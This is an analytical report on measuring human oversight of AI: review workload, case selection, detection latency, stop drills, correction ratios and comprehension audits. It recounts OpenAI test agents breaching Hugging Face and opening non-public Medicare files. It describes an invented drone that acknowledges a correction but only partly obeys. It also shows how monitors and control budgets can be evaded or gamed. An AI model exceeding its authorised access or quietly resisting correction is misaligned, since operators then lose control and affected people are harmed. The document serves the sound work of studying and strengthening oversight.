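The ratio here is 50 ÷ 12, or about 4.2. When it is above 1, staff cannot check everything to the office's own standard, however diligent they are. The two reviewers can check 240 claims properly and leave 760 unread, or give every claim about a quarter of the time it needs, and the log will show 1,000 decisions in both cases.

Both parts of the ratio can be manipulated. A manager can lower the ratio to 0.9 by declaring that a careful check takes 40 seconds, without changing anything else. A sounder standard is the time reviewers need to reach an acceptable detection rate on files with planted errors. The hours available should exclude time reviewers spend on the telephone. If that leaves eight hours instead of twelve, the ratio is 6.3.

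Naito (2026) states the same condition as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L the time each one needs and C the reviewer time available, in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on institutions flooded with AI-written submissions. He divides L into the time needed to work out what kind of statement one is reading, to judge it and to respond. Offices easily forget the time for responding. If A checked all 1,000 claims, she would reverse about 28, and a ten-minute letter for each reversal would add nearly five hours to the day's work. A reversal would then take 13 minutes and an approval three, which gives a hurried reviewer a reason to approve.

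### Choosing which cases to check

Coverage is the share of cases that a person examines. The insurer's coverage is 24% (240 of 1,000 cases) if examining a case means checking it carefully, and up to 100% if it means opening the file. An office can also weight coverage by stakes, dividing the total importance of the cases examined by the total importance of all cases. Suppose a mistaken refusal is three times as bad as a mistaken payment, so each refusal counts as 3 and each payment as 1. The table compares three ways of allocating the same 240 checks.

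| Cases chosen | Coverage by cases | Coverage by stakes | Wrong payments reached (of 16) | Wrong refusals reached (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 24% | 24% | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| All 200 refusals and 40 random payments | 24% | 46% | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| The riskiest 24% of each group | 24% | 24% | 12.0 | 3.0 |

The last row assumes a risk score that puts three-quarters of the errors among the files it ranks highest. Random selection and checking every refusal both reach 4.8 errors, but checking every refusal protects every customer whom the system wrongly refused. Selecting by risk score reaches 15 errors with no increase in either kind of coverage. If careful checks catch 90% of the errors they reach, the office corrects 13.5 a day with the score and 4.3 without it. Coverage is therefore a poor guide to how many errors reach a person unless we also know how the office picked the cases.

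Ranking can work well in practice. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) used an AI judge to rank translations of English sentences into formal logic, so that people could correct the likely mistakes first. Reviewing translations at the front of the queue raised accuracy more than reviewing the same share later on. The judge's uncertainty was especially useful, since in most comparisons accuracy was lower where the judge could not decide than where it had rejected the original translation and proposed a better one.

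Formulas for choosing the best cut-off usually depend on assumptions that an office doesn't know to be true. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) shows how to set thresholds under a fixed review budget, but it assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities and that reviewers are always right.

### When the AI system does the choosing

The easiest risk score to obtain is the AI system's own confidence. Some programmers already use AI to direct their attention. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25% of the developers surveyed used AI to decide which changes to look at within a piece of work, and 13% used it to decide which pieces of work to look at first.

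Reviewing only low-confidence recommendations misses the errors that the model makes with high confidence. Suppose the insurer's model sends reviewers its 240 least confident recommendations, and these contain 12 of the day's 20 errors. Reviewers who catch 90% of the errors in their queue correct 10.8, or 54% of the total. The eight errors outside the queue take effect without review. If an update then makes the model overconfident about storm damage, more of its errors will bypass the queue. The reviewers will find fewer errors, and their manager may conclude that the model has improved.

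Ordinary review of some unflagged cases limits the harm from errors the AI misses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for SNAP, the American food-assistance programme, where authorities try to keep payment errors below a target. When the simulated AI flagged only 60% of detectable errors instead of 80%, 17 jurisdictions still met the target if staff reviewed only flagged cases, and 25 did if staff also reviewed some of the others in the ordinary way. However, flagged cases got no second review under the combined arrangement, so any error the first reviewer failed to correct remained.

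To estimate how many errors the model's selection misses, the insurer could reserve 40 of its 240 daily checks for a random sample of the claims the model did not select. Suppose that each day 11 errors are in the 200 claims the model selects and nine are in the other 800. Over 50 working days, the random checks would cover 2,000 of the 40,000 unselected claims and find about 22 errors. That scales up to nearly nine a day, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly six to 13. By moving 40 checks to the random sample, the insurer would lose about one error a day that the model's selection would have included, though the random checks would recover almost half of that loss.

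### Human review needed for a reliability target

Two AI systems that are equally accurate may need very different amounts of review, because one is better at signalling when it is wrong. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured this with 16 systems and 750 clinical audits, each a question about a patient's record, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Every system gave a verdict and a percentage for its confidence. Verdicts at or above a confidence threshold stood, and the rest counted as going to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then

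R = c × a + (1 − c) × r

where c is the share of verdicts that stand without review, a is the share of those that are right, and r is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. The researchers set each system's threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half. To qualify, a system needed a 95% lower confidence bound at or above the target, so a good average was not enough.

Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed a human to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 audits. The difference arises because Sonnet 5's unreviewed verdicts were more accurate: putting the published figures into the formula gives about 84% right, against 78% for GPT-5.4. Neither system's confidence was a strong signal of whether its verdict was right. Given one right and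 one wrong verdict, Sonnet 5 had stated more confidence in the right one about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60%, where guessing would give 50%.

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers were right 90% of the time (r = 90%), but no clinician reviewed any cases in the study. They report that Sonnet 5 would still qualify if reviewers were right 68% of the time, while GPT-5.4 would need 81%. The 90% assumption may well be optimistic, since the cases in which a system is least confident are probably harder for people too, and a clinician with 200 of them in a queue will not consider each one afresh.

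The review share at a single target can also differ widely between similar systems. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the better signal, yet Qwen needed 61.9% review and MiniMax 33.9%. Qwen stated its confidence in coarse steps, so the nearest usable threshold sent far more cases to review than the target required. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values and met the target only when people reviewed every case. A buyer should therefore compare systems over a range of targets, also because the 76% target is only a few points above what Qwen and MiniMax achieved alone. At 85%, every system needed people to review more than 90% of cases. This is partly due to the assumed 90% ceiling on reviewer accuracy and a safety margin in choosing thresholds, but selecting cases by stated confidence still saved little work at the higher target.

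### Twenty seconds in Gaza, 1.2 seconds at Cigna

Two journalistic investigations have made review time a public issue. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham published *"Lavender": The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* in +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender to him as a system that marked people as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike and handled dozens a day. The main check was whether the person was a man. According to the officers, the army had earlier checked a sample of several hundred targets by hand, estimated the system's accuracy at about 90%, and then allowed staff to adopt its lists.

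The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he was deeply troubled by the reports. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers: Israeli Military's Use of Digital Tools in Gaza* (September 2024) drew on official statements, press reports and interviews, and concluded that such tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations and risked violations of the laws of war. The 20-second figure still rests on the officers' testimony.

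If that testimony is accurate, the shortage of time was only part of the problem. Twenty seconds may be enough to establish that a person is a man. That check can catch a woman whom the system marked by mistake, but a male civilian would pass it even if the officer spent ten minutes. Any time standard therefore has to specify what the officer is checking.

The second case is PxDx, a system used by the insurer Cigna and described by Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. PxDx compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna would pay for, and passed the mismatches to company doctors to refuse. Internal records showed that the doctors refused over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. A former Cigna doctor said that refusing 50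 at a time took ten seconds.

These refusals took about 100 hours in total, but would have taken 15,000 hours at three minutes each. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and rejected the description of doctors refusing claims without examining them. It said that PxDx sped up payment for routine tests and that no one lost care, because the review came after treatment. Matching a code to a list does take less than three minutes, as the company's defense implies. But 1.2 seconds is too short to open a patient's file, and a patient who has already had the test still receives the bill.

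A committee of the US House of Representatives wrote to Cigna about PxDx in May 2023, and patients sued the company in California that July. In 2025 a federal judge let part of their case proceed. Under a California law in force since January 2025, an insurer can refuse care as medically unnecessary only if a licensed physician or other qualified health professional makes the decision, not an AI tool alone. This requirement would not by itself prevent a doctor from approving 50 refusals in ten seconds.

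### More output than people can review

The thin review at Cigna did not depend on a rise in claims, but elsewhere AI has increased the amount of work that people have to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

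The company reached the target after ten months. By then it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The typical pull request had also grown from 35 changed lines to 61, which that number doesn't reflect. The share of pull requests that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

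For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end. People reviewed 89 of the 100 and about 211 of the 310, so the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. A manager who tracked only completed reviews would have seen what looked like a large increase in oversight.

Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of pull requests, down from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications, distinguishes "ceremonial" review, which is formal sign-off, from "substantive" review, which questions the evidence. It reports repeated warnings that overload turns substantive review into ceremonial review. A single silent approval is weak evidence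 of ceremonial review, because the reviewer may have read good code and had nothing to add. Habit or haste becomes the more likely explanation when silent approvals double and comments don't.

He et al. found no sign that quality dropped suddenly. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These coarse signals miss security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. Reviewers were not neglecting AI-written code in particular. After allowing for author, month and size, it was as likely as other code to get a human review, and it took about 20% longer from first review to merging. The study covered one company with unlimited AI budgets and a public target, so other companies may see smaller changes.

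Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with such traces. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that it came from a few prolific people. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. But only about half of that group's work was reviewed in early 2024, before the analysis could detect any AI use, so not all of the difference is due to AI.

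Studies disagree on whether AI-written code takes more effort to check. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-written code than human-written code, but He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by a person and an AI together closed without explicit review, and that those from contributors with little ownership of the code got less scrutiny than those from core members.

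Naito turns this into a general argument: review becomes nominal once the load persistently exceeds capacity. His reasoning depends on different rates of growth. Submissions can grow by a percentage each year, while hiring usually adds a fixed number of people. If capacity stays fixed and starts at s times the load, and the load grows at an annual rate g, the load overtakes capacity after

t = ln(s) ÷ ln(1 + g) years

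Suppose the insurer hires until it has nine reviewers, who together have 54 hours a day for 50 hours of work. If the load grows by 30% a year, they fall behind in three and a half months. Doubling the staff to 18 delays that by another 2.6 years. If growth were also cut to 15%, the 18 reviewers would keep up for 5.5 years instead of 2.9. Naito therefore wants institutions to limit the load they admit, using countable features such as the number of claims in a patent application.

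Naito's model has no measured values for real institutions, and he restricts it to fields where errors are grave, no mechanical check exists, a person or organisation is accountable and anyone may submit. An insurer with a fixed number of customers only partly fits. The argument also fails if reviewers' capacity grows exponentially too, and faster than the load. AI tools might achieve that, as automated review did at the software company. Naito replies that an automated checker needs checking wherever a person remains accountable. That is fair, but an automated check can still leave fewer errors than tired people do, so the model supports a prediction about human review more firmly than one about harm.

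His best evidence on review time comes from patent offices. According to research he cites, after promotions that cut their hours per application, examiners searched less, granted more patents and, on average, granted less valid ones. He also explains why an institution may not notice that its reviews are getting worse. Suppose the insurer's volume doubles to 2,000 claims a day and its reviewers' detection rate halves from 90% to 45%. The reviewers still catch 18 errors a day, but the number they miss rises from two to 22.

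### Why time is necessary but proves little

At 250 words a minute, a reviewer can read about 180 words in 43 seconds, so she cannot catch an error on a page she had no time to reach. A very short review time can therefore rule out certain checks, which makes it strong evidence against a claim of careful review, while a long review time is much weaker evidence for such a claim.

Software usually measures review time by how long a file stays open. If a reviewer leaves a claim open during an hour's lunch, that hour counts as review time, and if she handled 500 claims that day, her average rises by about seven seconds. Chan and colleagues propose software that classifies what researchers do on their screens, including how long they spend reviewing AI output. They concede that it would miss mental effort and any thinking away from the computer. It would also monitor staff closely, and they may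 respond by keeping the review window in front when they aren't reviewing.

An average review time can hide rushed decisions, which matter most. If the insurer's reviewers spend 170 seconds on each of 240 claims and three seconds on each of the other 760, the average is 43 seconds, the same as if they had given every claim equal time, but the median is three. An office should publish the distribution, or at least the share of decisions made faster than anyone could do the required check. It should report approvals and reversals separately, and break the results down by time of day, since testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session. It should also count batch decisions separately. Cigna's figure of 1.2 seconds is total time divided by the number of claims, so when a doctor signs 50 refusals together, it treats that single decision as 50 quick ones.

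Locking the "approve" button for a minimum time does not ensure careful review. A one-minute lock on 1,000 claims would take nearly 17 hours, so two reviewers could comply only by opening several files at once and letting the locks run simultaneously. Even with enough staff, reviewers can wait out a lock while reading something else, and forced delays did not help in Wolfe and colleagues' experiments. A cluster of decisions just after the lock opens suggests that reviewers are waiting it out, but staff who know the office checks for this can wait a little longer.

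Comparing review time with results is more informative, but case difficulty distorts the comparison. Reviewers spend more time on hard files, which contain more errors, so in retrospectives like those that Chan and colleagues propose, long reviews may appear to miss more errors. The insurer can remove that problem by randomly assigning old files to a 43-second or a three-minute check. If reviewers catch 40% of planted errors in the short check and 90% in the long one, the extra time is worth paying for. If they catch 40% in both, they need better information or training, and hiring more reviewers to lower the workload ratio would waste money.

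## Measuring whether people can stop or correct the system in time

A reviewer can give a file all the time it needs and still reach it after the money has gone. People can stop a system's harmful action only if

time to detect + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect < time until the harm is irreversible

The time to detect, or detection latency, starts when the harmful action occurs, as recorded in the system's log. It should end when a responsible person acknowledges the alert, because an alert sent at 2 a.m. may reach an inbox that nobody is watching. The time to decide runs from that acknowledgement until someone orders a stop. The stop takes effect only when the last harmful action is over. The office should take that time from the payment system, because the AI's control panel may show "stopped" while queued payments are still going out.

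No log contains the right-hand side of the condition, the time available for a correction. The office has to work it out from facts such as how long after a payment the bank will still recall it, and the answer varies by type of harm.

Suppose a fault makes the insurer's system send a wrong payment of £2,000 every three minutes. The bank will recall any payment sent within the last 90 minutes, and stopping the system automatically recalls all such payments. Nine in ten faults happen during office hours. The rest happen at night, when nobody notices for six hours.

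| | Detect (minutes) | Decide (minutes) | Take effect (minutes) | Total (minutes) | Payments lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-hours fault | 10 | 10 | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| Night fault | 360 | 10 | 5 | 375 | 95 |
| Average of ten faults | 45 | 10 | 5 | 60 | 9.5 |

The average of 60 minutes is well within the limit, but one fault in ten costs the insurer £190,000. Quick responses don't make up for the slow one, because stopping a fault after 25 minutes saves no more money than stopping it after 80. A manager should report the share of faults that staff stopped in time, here 90%, along with the slowest cases. She should add up the three intervals for each fault before summarising across faults, because a night shift that notices a fault late may also decide slowly.

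In the slow case, money would be better spent on faster alerts than on faster decisions. Halving the time to decide would cut the night total from 375 minutes to 370 and save one or two payments. An alarm that woke someone within an hour would cut it to 75 minutes and save them all. The insurer could also hold night payments until morning, which would allow more time before the harm became irreversible. Some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file, are irreversible immediately, so a person can prevent the harm only by refusing permission beforehand.

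### Detection latency in two incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. A security alert at OpenAI followed on 19 July, and on 20 July the company concluded that its agents were the likely source, nine days after the compromise began and a week after it ended.

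Detection latency depends on who counts as a responsible person. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team noticed early warning signs in late May, but that the leaders in charge of incident response did not learn what the signs meant. If detection only required any employee to see a warning sign, OpenAI would have detected the problem about six weeks before the attack.

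The second incident took much longer to come to light. On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was already early morning on 19 June in Australia, so an investigator who combined the two countries' records without converting the times could get the date wrong by a day. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

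| Event | Date in Australia | Days since the files were opened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 12 August at the latest | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's security staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The Prime Minister's office learns of it | About 19 September | 92 |

The email arrived at 2.42 a.m. in an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff found it in a daily check nearly 36 hours later. OpenAI could claim a latency of 54 days, and the agency could claim a day and a half from the email's arrival, but neither figure measures how long the Australian government did not know.

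The agency's own monitoring never detected the breach, so it has no detection time to report. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*, report that the Prime Minister promised investigators would examine why government systems had failed to detect it. The agency's monitoring log should record this case as "not detected after 84 days", because leaving it blank would improve the average detection time by dropping the worst result.

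Undiscovered incidents also make the average latency look better than it is, as they do in retrospectives. OpenAI found the Medicare case by reviewing what it described as billions of test and training runs. A search this thorough can make the average look worse because it turns up old cases.

OpenAI has since set a target of notifying staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule handles slow decisions well because hesitation leads to a pause. OpenAI is also working on automatic termination for cases where nobody answers, which would shorten the worst delays.

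The notification target is measured from the flag, so it doesn't capture how long harmful activity went unflagged. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company had already used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the claim is weak evidence of how quickly they would catch an unfamiliar failure.

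An OpenAI executive told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that real-time monitoring had let the company report another unauthorised access, to the government of New South Wales, within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). That would be much faster than the 83 days if the 48 hours began with the access. If they began when OpenAI discovered it, the fair comparison is with the roughly 29 days OpenAI took to report the Medicare case after recording it.

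### The correction impact ratio

People often want a system to change course, which is harder to verify than a stop. An AI agent can acknowledge an instruction and then plan around it. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, a proposal for governing military AI agents, measures the result with a correction impact ratio:

correction impact ratio = change in behaviour achieved ÷ change in behaviour intended

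A ratio of 1 means the correction worked fully, and a ratio near 0 means the system carried on as before. Sahoo would certify a system only if it scores at least 0.9 for large corrections and 0.6 for moderate ones.

In Sahoo's invented scenario, eight surveillance drones are watching a river crossing when an enemy feeds them false sensor data about a target. The commander tells them to disregard it. Of the three drones that had accepted the data, two comply fully. The third acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time away from the target, so its ratio is 0.4. A log of acknowledged orders would show three successes. The mean ratio of the three drones is 0.8, which is above the threshold for a moderate correction, so an operator needs to see the lowest ratio as well as the average.

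The ratio depends on the unit used to measure behaviour. Suppose the insurer's managers withdraw the rule that let the system pay small storm claims without photographs, and these payments fall from 60 a day, worth £15,000, to 24 a day, worth £10,800. The ratio is 0.6 (36 ÷ 60) when measured in claims, but 0.28 (£4,200 ÷ £15,000) when measured in money. The system would pass if the managers counted claims and called the correction moderate, but fail if they counted money or called the correction large. The ratio is of little use if the supplier makes these choices after seeing the results, so the insurer should fix the unit and the size category before it issues the correction.

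The ratio can also miss a system that overreacts. If the insurer's system stopped paying 120 storm claims when the managers meant to stop 60, the ratio would be 2. Sahoo caps the measure at the maximum score when combining it with five others in a Control Quality Score, so this overreaction would score the same as perfect compliance.

Small changes can go unnoticed if nobody measures the ratio again. Suppose the system stops making all 60 daily payments on the first day, for a ratio of 1, but then makes two more of them a day with each passing week. Each week's change looks too small to correct, but after ten weeks the system makes 20 of these payments a day and the ratio has fallen to 0.67.

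Sahoo also proposes detecting resistance early with "control probes", which are small, inconsequential corrections that look like routine commands. The probes are easy to run often, but a system may obey them because little depends on them. The third drone in the scenario resisted because it had collected the most evidence for the false target, and a trivial order about something else might not have revealed that resistance.

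### The irreversibility budget

Sahoo's irreversibility budget limits how much an agent can do before a person must check its actions. Each action gets a score from 0 to 1, where 0 means that someone can fully undo it. The system adds up the scores, and when the total reaches a limit set by the commander, it pauses until a person authorises it to continue. This helps with the timing condition because the pause does not depend on anyone noticing a problem.

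The budget is meant to catch small actions that add up. In the scenario, each drone has a budget of 5.0, so one that takes only actions scored at 0.1 must pause after 50 of them. The eight drones also share a budget of 25.0. Without the shared budget, each drone could use 4.9 without pausing, for a total of 39.2.

Small actions can still go unchecked if their scores are too low. If the insurer scores each payment at 0.01 because the bank can usually recall it, the system does not pause until the 500th payment. If the insurer scores each payment at 0 for the same reason, the payments never trigger a pause. A payment's score should rise once the recall period ends, but the formula adds the score when the payment is made and does not revise it later.

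Some actions can be reversed individually but not in combination. For example, an agent can safely delete either the original or the backup of some data, but deleting both loses the data. If each deletion scores 0.1, that loss uses 0.2 of the budget. The scores therefore have to depend on what the agent has already done. Sahoo also proposes that agents present their planned actions and projected budget use in advance, which gives a person who understands the plan a chance to spot such combinations.

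A budget can also fail to stop large actions. Each action scores at most 1, so a drone with a budget of 5.0 could take four completely irreversible actions without pausing. The fifth would trigger the pause only after it had happened, unless the system counted each action's projected score before taking it. A budget therefore needs a separate rule requiring a person to approve any single action above a certain score.

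These choices involve a conflict of interest. A commander who wants fewer interruptions can raise the limit, and a developer who wants the agent to seem efficient can lower the scores. Someone who does not benefit from uninterrupted operation should set the scores and check whether they would have made the system pause before the damage in past incidents. Even a well-placed pause achieves little if the person approves every continuation by habit, as many users of coding agents seem to do with permission prompts.

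### Correcting an error without causing another

The correction impact ratio covers only the behaviour that someone wanted to change. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also looked for new problems. They replayed patient records to AI systems in stages, so each system had to recommend tests and treatments using only the information available at that point. When a system made its first serious error, the researchers copied the case and continued each copy with different feedback. In one copy, the system received only a rejection and a request to reconsider. In another, it received an explanation of the problem, the right action and the reasons for it.

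Annotators with clinical backgrounds assessed 150 of these errors without knowing which feedback the system had received. They judged whether the original error persisted at the next stage and whether a new, unrelated problem that could harm the patient appeared within two stages. Senior physicians settled the largest disagreements.

| Feedback | Original error resolved | Resolved, and the next decision acceptable and safe | New unsafe problem within two stages |
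|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection only | 24.8% | 15.0% | 19.7% |
| Explained correction | 73.6% | 56.0% | 30.2% |

An explained correction resolved about 74% of errors, roughly three times as many as a rejection. The same content in ordinary prose resolved 72.6%, so the format made little difference. But only 39.6% of errors ended with the original mistake resolved, an acceptable decision and no new unsafe problem within two stages. A hospital that counted only resolved errors would report nearly twice the success rate given by this stricter measure.

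The difference in new problems is less certain than the difference in resolved errors. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in new problems runs from about 2 to 19 percentage points. Clinicians also disagree about what counts as harmful. In a separate pilot, ten annotators rated the same 50 errors, and their agreement on potential harm was only slightly better than chance. The systems worked from old records, so no patient received the recommended treatment.

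Chen and colleagues suggest that the new problems arose because the systems kept relying on a correction after new test results had made it out of date. Faulty corrections explain few of them. In support, they report that claims not backed by the latest evidence made up 21% of new unsafe problems after an explained correction and 13% after a rejection. The same could happen at the insurer if a reviewer told the system to treat a roof as sound and a surveyor's report the next day showed that it was not. Someone therefore has to check a corrected case again.

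The study is also relevant to the timing condition. A doctor can reject a recommendation in a second, but the rejection usually fails, and she needs longer to explain what is wrong with the recommendation. An organisation that times only the rejection will underestimate how long an effective correction takes.

### Stop drills and takeover tests

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call it an error to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control. A stop drill tests both the button and the people who would use it. At the insurer, a tester could make the system send dummy payments to an account the insurer owns. The tester records when the first payment leaves, when someone notices, when that person orders a stop and when the last payment leaves. The tester also checks whether another copy of the system keeps running or a scheduled restart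 reverses the stop. If dummy payments could disrupt real ones, the tester should run the drill on a copy of the system.

EU rules for algorithmic trading (Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589) require investment firms to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. It cannot undo trades that have already gone through. A drill that times these cancellations therefore does not measure how much a firm might lose before someone cancels the orders, or how long it would need to sell what it had bought by mistake.

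The collapse of the American trading firm Knight Capital shows how costly delays in detecting and correcting a fault can be. On 1 August 2012 faulty software sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails referring to an error before the market opened, but the firm had not designed these as alerts and staff generally did not read them. When staff tried to fix the problem, they made it worse by removing new software from the servers where it was working correctly. Testing only whether staff could shut the system down would not have revealed these weaknesses in detection and correction.

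In many settings, stopping the system is not enough because someone has to carry on its work. For example, a car that stops in the fast lane is dangerous. A takeover test measures how long a person needs to resume control and how well they then perform. Disengagement counts show how often drivers took over, but not how long they needed to do so.

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 drivers resume control in a simulator at 70 miles an hour, without an emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, enough time for a car at that speed to travel about 60 and 800 metres respectively. A carmaker that planned for the average driver would therefore leave the slowest far too little road. People may respond faster in an emergency, but they won't necessarily respond well.

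Drivers also need time to regain full control after they take the wheel. *Transition to manual* (Merat et al., 2014), another simulator study, found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation switched off. A test that stops timing when the driver touches the wheel leaves out most of this period. A similar test at the insurer would time how soon a reviewer opens the queue after the AI fails, without checking whether her first decisions are right.

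Merat and colleagues also compared switching the automation off at regular intervals with switching it off when drivers had been looking away from the road. Drivers steered more steadily when the switch-off was predictable. This is a reason to distrust announced drills, although the comparison does not isolate the effect of surprise, because drivers in the less predictable condition were also distracted.

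An announced drill at the insurer mainly measures how long the stop takes to take effect. It is a poor test of detection, because everyone is waiting for the fault, and it makes the decision too easy, because staff know that the fault is real and that nobody will blame them for stopping the system. On an ordinary night, a reviewer who sees an odd pattern may wonder whether it is a data error and hesitate to halt hundreds of valid payments. The insurer can test this better with drills that, like planted errors, come at times staff cannot predict, including nights, and that include some harmless anomalies. It should report the results of announced and unannounced drills separately.

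Successful drills leave considerable uncertainty about rare failures. If staff stop the system in time in all 20 drills, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level, even if the drills resemble real faults perfectly. Real faults probably differ from drills, because testers can only stage faults that someone has thought of, and they normally leave the alarm and the stop button working. A real network failure could disable both while the system continues to send payments.

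## Measuring understanding, skill and felt control

A stop button is of little use to someone who cannot tell whether the system has gone wrong. Suppose the insurer's old model often accepted forged invoices, so Reviewer A learned to check invoices closely. An update fixes that weakness, but the new version misreads photographs of repaired roofs. Reviewer A still has three minutes per file and full authority to reverse a recommendation, but she spends most of that time on the invoice. The log shows the same coverage and review time as before, and perhaps the same override rate.

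*Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes a mismatch between systems that adapt to new data and people whose understanding of them stays the same. Developers often respond with more explanation than a person can absorb, and some people then give up and follow either their intuition or the machine. Reviewers can also lose knowledge they once had, because the AI now does the work that kept it fresh. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) quotes an Anthropic employee who said of some days, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

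### Comprehension audits

Their remedy resembles the oral examination of a thesis. They designed it for companies that use AI to develop AI, where a single piece of work, such as a completed experiment or a new training dataset, may consist of hundreds of code changes.

Auditors independent of the team first learn the company's systems and follow its work as it proceeds. They select a piece of work at random, for its importance, or because something suggests nobody has looked at it closely. They study the code and records without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice. For up to about ninety minutes, the people responsible explain what they made, why they designed it that way and how it could fail. They may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to analyse it or answer for them. They must also disclose anything they learned only after finishing the work.

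The audit requires the team to have a thorough grasp of the design, the behaviour of the software and the process that led to it, and good familiarity with the main findings and the analysis of results. The team does not have to explain an AI model's behaviour beyond what the industry in general understands. The standard is collective, so for each important question at least one person in the room must have an adequate answer.

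The team can pass, pass on condition that it fixes a lesser gap by a deadline, or fail. A failure pauses the release of every system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the team shows the auditors that it has closed the gap. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw earlier releases. The team can appeal, but the pause stays in force during the appeal.

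An invented case in the paper shows why auditors need to ask follow-up questions. A team has built software that tests many versions of an AI model and automatically promotes the best one. The team's leader describes the design well, but when an auditor asks what happens to a test run that stops early, he answers that the software excludes it. A colleague opens the code and finds that the software fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a version could win on tests it never finished. The team fails the audit, although someone had reviewed every change and the usual measures of the process all looked good.

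### Costs, grading and coaching

Comprehension audits are still only a proposal. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of company staff time, or roughly 45 and seven hours per audit, excluding access setup and auditor training. That is a modest amount of time for a frontier AI company, but a lot to spend checking whether a claims reviewer understood a £2,000 payment. The insurer would do better to audit the managers who approve changes to the model, since one change affects thousands of claims.

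The number 22 comes from the chance of finding at least one failure. If a share q of the work would fail and the auditors examine n pieces at random, then

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Auditors need 22 audits for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if the true failure rate, q, is 10%, and 45 audits if q is 5%. The formula assumes that they recognise every failure. If they miss half and q is 10%, the chance of finding at least one in 22 audits is only 68%.

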